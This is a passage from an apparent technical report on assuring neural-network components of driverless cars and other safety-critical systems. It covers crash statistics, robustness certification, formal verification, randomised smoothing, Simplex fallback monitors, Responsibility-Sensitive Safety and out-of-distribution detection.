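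Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and described the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage and aren't required to.

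### Injuries and deaths

The statistical case is strong for injuries. Kalra and Paddock estimated that proving a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has driven more than that, and its reduction is about four times as large. There is also useful evidence about pedestrians, the main concern in this example. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark.

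At the average American rate, 271.3 million miles would produce 2.96 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the result would just miss the usual 95% standard, because a fleet no safer than average would have a 5.2% chance of doing at least as well. With one death that chance would be 21%, and with two deaths it would be 43%. The true benchmark may be lower or higher, since the national rate includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways.

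Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its totals imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark of 58. Allowing for chance, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. But any number of the three crashes, including none, could have been fatal, so the totals are compatible with a death rate anywhere from zero to about the national average.

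It is plausible that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries, because Waymo's cars don't drink or get distracted, and the company designs them to obey speed limits. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a predictor can make mistakes that people rarely make. A car that fails to see a person lying on the road might have very few crashes, with an unusually high share of deaths among them. Only more miles can rule this out. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate is close to the human average. A safer fleet would need even more, because it would have fewer deaths to count.

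A system with a low average failure rate can still have a serious fault that affects a few people. Whether that low rate should protect a manufacturer in court is a separate question, covered in a later section.

### A certificate for a black box

Testing the predictor by itself is much faster than driving. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning such tests into a certificate that regulators could require before a system goes into use. The regulator first sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of perturbations that the predictor must withstand, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise.

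An examiner then applies two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need the predictor's outputs but not its weights. For a pedestrian detector, the examiner draws n images that the detector classifies correctly. RoMA makes random changes to each image within the range ε and records the highest score for any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the curve to calculate the probability that such a random change would cause an error.

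gRoMA averages these probabilities over all n images and adds a margin m for the luck of the draw. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by m or more ≤ e^(−2nm²)

The detector passes if the measured average plus the margin is no higher than δ.

Hoeffding's inequality works well for modest claims. With δ = 1% and 99% confidence, it requires about 23,000 images for a detector that never fails in the test. But Levy and Perl use the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ as their example, and δ must then be below that figure, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. A simple count of failures would need far fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. The aviation limit is also per hour of operation, while RoMA's result is per perturbed image, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an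 hour.

The bell curve is another weakness. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, but a few thousand samples will rarely include anything beyond four. The examiner can check that the curve fits the middle of the data, but has to assume that it fits the far end, where the failures are. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer on small aircraft networks of about 300 units. That would be accurate enough for a limit of several per cent, but not for a limit of 10⁻⁹, which is ten million times smaller than a 1% error.

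Like road testing, the certificate depends on test conditions matching those in use. The images must be typical of the car's surroundings, and the artificial glare and scratches must resemble real ones. Levy and Perl exclude inputs outside the tested range from the certificate and leave them to a runtime monitor, a separate component that detects them. The procedure also starts with images the detector gets right, so a detector that missed every child could pass, because no picture of a child would enter the sample.

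Levy and Perl describe how their method would apply to an automatic braking system but have not yet certified a real one. Their proposal that a regulator publish δ before testing begins doesn't depend on RoMA and may prove more useful than RoMA itself. They note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess risk and demonstrate accuracy but gives no number for an acceptable failure rate. Someone must choose that rate, λ, before an engineer can calculate 3/λ.

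## Proving properties of a network mathematically

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody has tried, so a car that drives 275 million miles without a death may still have a rare fault. A proof rules out such a fault, provided that engineers chose the right property and the right set of inputs.

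### A proof for two units

Take a network with one input, x, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds up:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose a network takes an input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and outputs y, the distance between x and 0.5. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.15. This property holds because the maximum of y is 0.1, but a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, has to derive this from the network's weights.

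The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − x) both lie between 0 and 0.1. Adding the two intervals gives y ≤ 0.2, which is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.15. The method ignores that both units depend on the same x, so it allows for both reaching 0.1 at once, even though one of them is always zero.

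The verifier can recover this information by splitting the problem into cases:

- If x is at least 0.5, then ReLU(0.5 − x) is zero and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.1.
- If x is at most 0.5, then ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero and ReLU(0.5 − x) is at most 0.1.

In both cases y ≤ 0.1, and the two cases cover every x, so the bound is proved. If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 0.08, the same split would have led to a counterexample, x = 0.6.

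Better bounds sometimes make the split unnecessary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe linear bounds, which enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.05. Adding the upper lines for the two units gives

y ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.05 + 0.5(0.5 − x) + 0.05 = 0.1

Here x cancels out because the linear bounds are written in terms of x, unlike the intervals. For larger networks, the linear bounds are usually somewhat loose, so the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

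A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, so their failure to prove y ≤ 0.15 didn't mean the property was false.

### Why the number of cases can explode

A verifier needs to split a unit only if the unit's total can be positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. If n units are undecided in this way, they can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The number of undecided units depends on the set of inputs as well as the network, because a wider range of inputs leaves more units undecided. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that each undecided unit makes the bounds less precise, and that the loss compounds from layer to layer.

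Good verifiers skip most of the combinations, but probably no method can do so for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that seem equally hard.

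Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLU units. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or C". With true as 1 and false as 0, one unit is enough to test a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for n clauses outputs n if and only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

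This result is about the worst case, and pedestrian detectors aren't trained to solve logic puzzles. It explains why verifiers sometimes run out of time, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular trained network will take to verify.

### The aircraft study

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn left or right. Its original lookup table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

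The table shows some of the ten properties that the researchers checked in 2017.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
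| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Reluplex did this by delaying the splits. It assigns a value to every unit, lets some values break the ReLU rule, and then repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, tighter bounds often settled the rest. The property in the first row took about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

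The counterexample for the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. A further property, which isn't in the table of properties, was false for 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

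These results concern the advice the network gives. They don't prove that aircraft following it won't collide, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between 13 verifiers. Three of them solved all 186 problems from the ACAS Xu study, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

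A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The table shows the best verifier's result on five of the competition's problem sets, where both proofs and counterexamples count as solutions.

| Task | Weights and biases per network | Inputs per network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
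| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small images, simpler networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |

The best verifier solved every problem in the second row, where some networks have 37 million weights but no more than 308 inputs. The networks in the last row are far smaller, but it left 28 problems there unsolved, partly because the time limit was only 30 seconds. The CIFAR-100 problems are also harder than average because the team that proposed them had removed the easy ones.

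How far the inputs may vary matters just as much. In the indoor task, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The network most similar to a pedestrian detector is a simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels, while SMIRK's images have 133 times as many pixels.

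Developers can make proofs easier through certified training, which computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to keep those bounds tight. This lowers accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained this way for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier can prove that it stays correct on 35.5%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack, but the second figure is not backed by proof. Certified training does better for changes of up to 2/255, with 83.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.0% proven. Even on one network trained to be easy to verify, the competition's winning verifier ran out of time on 14% of the test images, with more than 16 minutes allowed for each.

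### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing uses a network's answers, without analysing its units. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in an image, run the network on many noisy copies and take the most common answer. The network and this vote together form a new predictor, the smoothed classifier.

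Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image can alter the outcome of the vote if its length is below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Length means the same here as in the section on random testing. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

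The proof is easiest to picture with two possible answers. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, all the copies with the wrong answer lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. If 99% of the copies have the right answer, the boundary is 2.33σ from the cloud's centre, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it has crossed and the vote changes. Any other arrangement of the wrong answers requires a move at least as long. The argument holds for a network of any size or design.

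The certificate covers every change within the radius, including those an attacker computes. It is still probabilistic, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network and the engineer has to estimate it from samples. They choose how much risk to accept that an unlucky sample makes the estimate too high. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius at the same confidence rises to only about 3.8σ.

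In 2019 this was the only method that could certify networks on full-sized ImageNet pictures. One smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered images right and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. Another, with stronger noise, got 44% right and had a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking allows each of the 150,528 numbers in such a picture to change by up to 4/255. Changing them all by that much produces a change of length 6.1, which even a radius of 3 doesn't cover.

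Sutton and colleagues object that sampling noise takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Their theorem on random perturbations explains why noise is a poor way to detect a network's instabilities. But a smoothed classifier only has to establish that some answer wins by a clear margin, such as 99% to 1%, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on the dimension. It doesn't have to find the rare changes that reverse an answer, because an exception with a probability of 10⁻²⁸ has no effect on the vote.

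The dimension still matters because it affects how much noise the network has to tolerate. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ, so σ must be at least about a quarter of the radius the engineer wants. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the noise had a total length of five times the distance to the boundary. Spread over 3,072 numbers, that noise has a σ of only 0.09 times the distance, and certifying the whole distance would take about 10²⁹ samples. The engineer therefore has to use much stronger noise. On an ImageNet picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, but the engineer can use it to certify only changes no longer than about 2. Accuracy falls because the network must recognise the object through all that noise. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel before the object disappears.

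The objection therefore doesn't rule out the smoothed classifier, but it helps explain why the method needs so much computation. A car that processes ten images a second would have to run the detector 10,000 times a second if the method used 1,000 copies of each image.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers model the network with exact real-number arithmetic, but the chip that runs it rounds. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A unit's total can therefore depend on the order in which the chip adds its inputs, and a property that holds for the ideal network may fail for the running one. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers used such effects to fool verifiers.

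Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee soundness. Verifiers can have ordinary bugs too. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier that came fourth, and one for the winner. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

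Engineers can close this gap, at least for small networks. They can calculate the largest rounding error that could build up and check that the network's output differs from the decision threshold by more than that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a condition under which additions and multiplications involve no rounding. They used it to prove that a network validates the check digit correctly for all 10¹⁶ possible card numbers. However, such a proof depends on the chip's settings. For example, another of their networks, which measures distances through a maze, is exact in 32-bit arithmetic but starts to make mistakes at 684 steps in a 16-bit format.

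### Small regions and missing specifications

Verifying an image classifier usually means proving that no small change to one particular image will change its classification. Verification researchers call this property local robustness. If a pedestrian takes a single step, the camera's next image is too different for the proof to cover. Even a proof for every image in a test set would leave most of the operating domain uncovered. The share of test images with a proof is therefore a test score, with the same limits as other test scores.

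ACAS Xu is easier in this respect because its inputs are physical quantities. A range of distances, angles and speeds describes a whole class of real encounters, and one proof can cover all of them. One set of problems in the 2026 competition takes a similar approach to images. It connects an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The combined network's only inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, so a verifier can check every image the generator would produce over a range of these values. The best verifiers solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the ranges are small, and as with any simulator, the proofs don't cover scenes the generator can't produce.

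Verifying a larger region still wouldn't show that the network's answer is right. Nobody can write "sees every pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, for the reasons given in the opening section. Engineers work around this as they do in testing, by starting from a labelled photograph. Without the label, a verifier could prove that a detector that misses a child will still miss that child under every small change to the image.

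When engineers can specify a task completely, they may not need a network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule such as the card check. Proofs are most valuable for tasks that are too complicated to specify completely but have a clear limit that the system must never exceed.

### A drug dose with a provable limit

Drug dosing is such a task. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much of it can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. Nobody can write down the ideal dose for every patient, but the safety requirement is simply that the concentration must never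 exceed a limit, C_safe.

A verifier can't prove this directly, because the requirement covers an unlimited number of doses and the concentration follows a curve. Sirman and colleagues therefore divided the proof into two parts. In their model of the body, a single dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it declines. The height of the peak is a constant k, which depends on the patient, times the dose. The network needs to satisfy only one condition:

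current concentration + k × dose ≤ C_safe

The condition must hold for every starting concentration up to the limit, and for all adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and whose temperature and blood count are within stated ranges. Because the condition involves no curves, a verifier called Marabou can check it.

The other part is a proof in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. If the concentration is below the limit when a dose is due, the condition on the network ensures that the new dose can't push the concentration over the limit. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 14, the network may choose only a dose that adds at most 6 units at its peak. If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, each dose's contribution is already declining when the next is due, so the concentration is still below the limit.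 The same argument then applies to the next dose, and so on for any number of doses.

The result covers a range of patients for an unlimited time, which testing could not do. But the network is far from ready for use in a hospital. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody has evaluated how well it treats infections. The condition sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. The model treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip. The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact concentration and that k is right for the patient. If failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer applies.

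The mathematics also has gaps. Sirman and colleagues point out that a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof, because Rocq assumes Marabou's result is correct without checking it. Their main theorem adds up only the doses that the controller has given and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although a similar argument could probably cover that.

Even so, the dosing network has an advantage over a pedestrian detector because its inputs are measurements from which engineers can calculate the danger as a number. The braking software in a driverless car is in a similar position. Engineers could prove that it stops the car in time for any reported distance and speed, but they would have to assume that the detector had reported the pedestrian.

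## Making a system safe when its predictor can fail

Engineers' main answer to a detector they can't verify is to have another part of the system catch its mistakes, so that a flawed component need not make the whole system flawed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats such protection during operation as a practical complement to proof and testing, which both leave gaps. How well it works in a car depends on whether the protecting part can detect that something has gone wrong.

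### A simple controller in reserve

A company can safely use a very fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct, as long as it checks the output. A short routine checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, a slow sorting program that engineers have proved correct sorts the input again.

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to machines. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the machine is normally run by a high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks and has no guarantee of safety. A runtime monitor hands control to a simpler, safe controller when necessary. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

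*Certified Control* (2021) describes how to decide when to switch to the fallback. The designer first defines a safe region, which excludes collisions and other unsafe outcomes. The recovery region is the smaller set of states within it from which the fallback can always keep the car safe. The monitor must switch before the car leaves the recovery region, because after that even perfect braking would be too late.

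A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle needs 4 + 20²/14 ≈ 32.6 metres to stop if its fallback controller takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the main controller can safely continue, so it must allow for the worst that controller could do before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it might travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s in that time, which raises the total distance needed to 35.5 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback if the obstacle is closer than that, regardless of how the main controller works.

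The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). Engineers usually verify the fallback in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this step. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. A related design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lets the system return at any time to the latest trajectory it has computed to be safe.

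### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other road users move, which makes the switching rule harder to write. No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas.

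The best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to B, while the rear car accelerates at a rate of up to a during its response time and then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

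If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. When the gap falls below this, the rear car has to start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it starts with a safe gap and always does this, it never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof also holds for the code compiled from the model.

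The proof depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it. An infinite B would remove that risk by treating every car ahead as stationary, but the safe gap in the example would grow to 54 metres and traffic would suffer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values. RSS also relies on assumptions about pedestrians, for example that someone waiting at a red light will stay on the sidewalk while the car has a green light. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car could kill them while following every rule, and it would not be responsible under RSS.

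Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can give too short a following distance, and corrected it. The original formula compares where the two cars stop, but if the rear car has better brakes, they can collide before either has stopped. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate during that time, the original formula gives a safe gap of 15 metres, but the car needs almost 20. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, so it didn't cover this case.

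Their other objections are harder to answer. The car has no exact figures for how well the vehicle ahead can brake, how slippery the road is or how worn its own brakes are. Assuming the worst everywhere would mean keeping the gap needed on an icy hill even on a flat, dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many narrow sets of conditions and proving safety within each. The car must then identify which set it is in, which it can do only with some probability.

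RSS also needs the positions and speeds of everything nearby. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if all other road users behave within the assumed limits and nothing else on the vehicle fails, only a sensing failure could lead to a safety incident. That is a real achievement for the planning software, but it does not reduce the detector's errors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) similarly argues that developers have RSS for planning but nothing comparable for perception, whose inherent limitations remain unsolved.

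### When the monitor can't see the danger

A monitor that uses the same list of objects as the main controller can't catch a pedestrian missing from that list. In the braking example, it would find no obstacle within 35.5 metres and let the car drive on without sounding an alarm.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that can work without machine learning from those that can't. A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted area belongs to the first group. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A driverless car is much harder to guard because the guard has to locate other road users.

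Engineers can give the guard its own simple sensing, such as a radar connected to the emergency brake. They can verify such a guard by conventional methods, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, until the guard detects an unknown obstruction and slams on the brakes. Such guards also miss whole classes of accident. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

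Braking isn't always a safe fallback. A nuclear power station has a shutdown state that its operators can usually reach and maintain, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may be hit from behind. To reach the shoulder instead, the fallback system has to detect the lane markings and a gap in the traffic, which requires much of the perception the engineers were trying to do without. Stopping can also cause trouble on city streets. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency responders.

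Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer, as nuclear power stations do. They put a safety system with differently designed perception between the main system and the emergency brake. The safety system also uses machine learning, so engineers can't fully verify it, but it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. In the cardboard-box example, it could have changed lanes before the brake was needed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise extends the fallback design from control to perception.

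This makes the ride smoother, but the emergency brake still provides the final guarantee. If the brake's simple sensors also miss the pedestrian, nothing else will stop the car.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor looks for signs that the predictor is in conditions it may not handle well. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from the differences they measured in normal driving.

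Researchers tested SelfOracle on simulated cars in 72 drives, adding darkness, rain and snow that were absent from the driving networks' training data. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

SelfChecker instead compares the output of each of the predictor's layers with the outputs that layer gave for training images of each category. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it uses point to a different category from the network's final answer. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues repeated SelfChecker's original test on a CIFAR-10 network with 80.5% accuracy. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the 1,955 wrong answers (64%) and 239 of the 8,045 right ones (3%). The error rate among the answers it did not flag was 8.3%, compared with 19.6% overall.

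A monitor with these rates would be much less useful for a more accurate predictor. If a detector were wrong about one image in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 46 false alarms for every correct one. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds. Engineers could make the system wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but the vehicle would then have less distance in which to brake. The rates may also be worse in unfamiliar conditions, since Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors of this type mainly suit inputs that resemble the training data.

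There is a theoretical reason to doubt that better monitors will solve the problem completely. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 paper on whether a training method can learn to recognise inputs from categories missing from its training data. As the number of training examples grows, a successful method's expected error must approach the lowest that the chosen family of predictors allows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a stated collection. They prove that no method can succeed if the collection includes every possible combination.

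Suppose the same blurred upright shape appears in 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the images a car encounters are unfamiliar, an image with that shape is familiar 95% of the time, so the best policy is to accept it. If half are unfamiliar, an image with that shape is unfamiliar 83% of the time, so the best policy is to reject it. The training data are identical in both cases because they contain only familiar images. Adding more of these images doesn't help, because they contain no information about how common unfamiliar ones will be.

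Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. In that case, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because there are so many possible images. At SMIRK's camera resolution, the number of possible greyscale images has more than 800,000 digits.

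The positive results on detecting unfamiliar inputs are more relevant to engineers than the negative ones. Detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the finding by Hein and colleagues that training against noise made no difference for familiar-looking photographs of new kinds of objects. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which doesn't require the same guarantee for all cases, and they report that detection works reasonably well in practice. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs, but they don't rule out a good one for a particular road and camera.

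Even a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar input would miss some errors, because predictors also fail on familiar inputs. SMIRK's detector, for example, failed on pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view.

### Two channels that fail together

If one detector isn't reliable enough, engineers can add another and have the car brake when either reports a pedestrian. Suppose each detector fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the car needs to brake). If the failures are independent, both detectors fail on the same demand once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, demands.

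A common-cause failure is one in which supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. If a share s of each detector's failures has a common cause, the probability that both fail is roughly

s × 10⁻⁴ + [(1 − s) × 10⁻⁴]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 times |
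| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 100% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |

If two detectors have 5% of their failures in common, the pair fails once in 200,000 demands, which is 20 times less often than one detector alone. Almost all of the pair's failures then come from shared causes, so making the detectors more different from each other would help far more than reducing the failures they don't share.

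The bottom row describes two copies of the same network running on the same images. Nuclear engineers know this problem from ordinary software. *GURU* cites operating experience in which the main concern about common-cause failure was faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

Different designs can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran every version on the same million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

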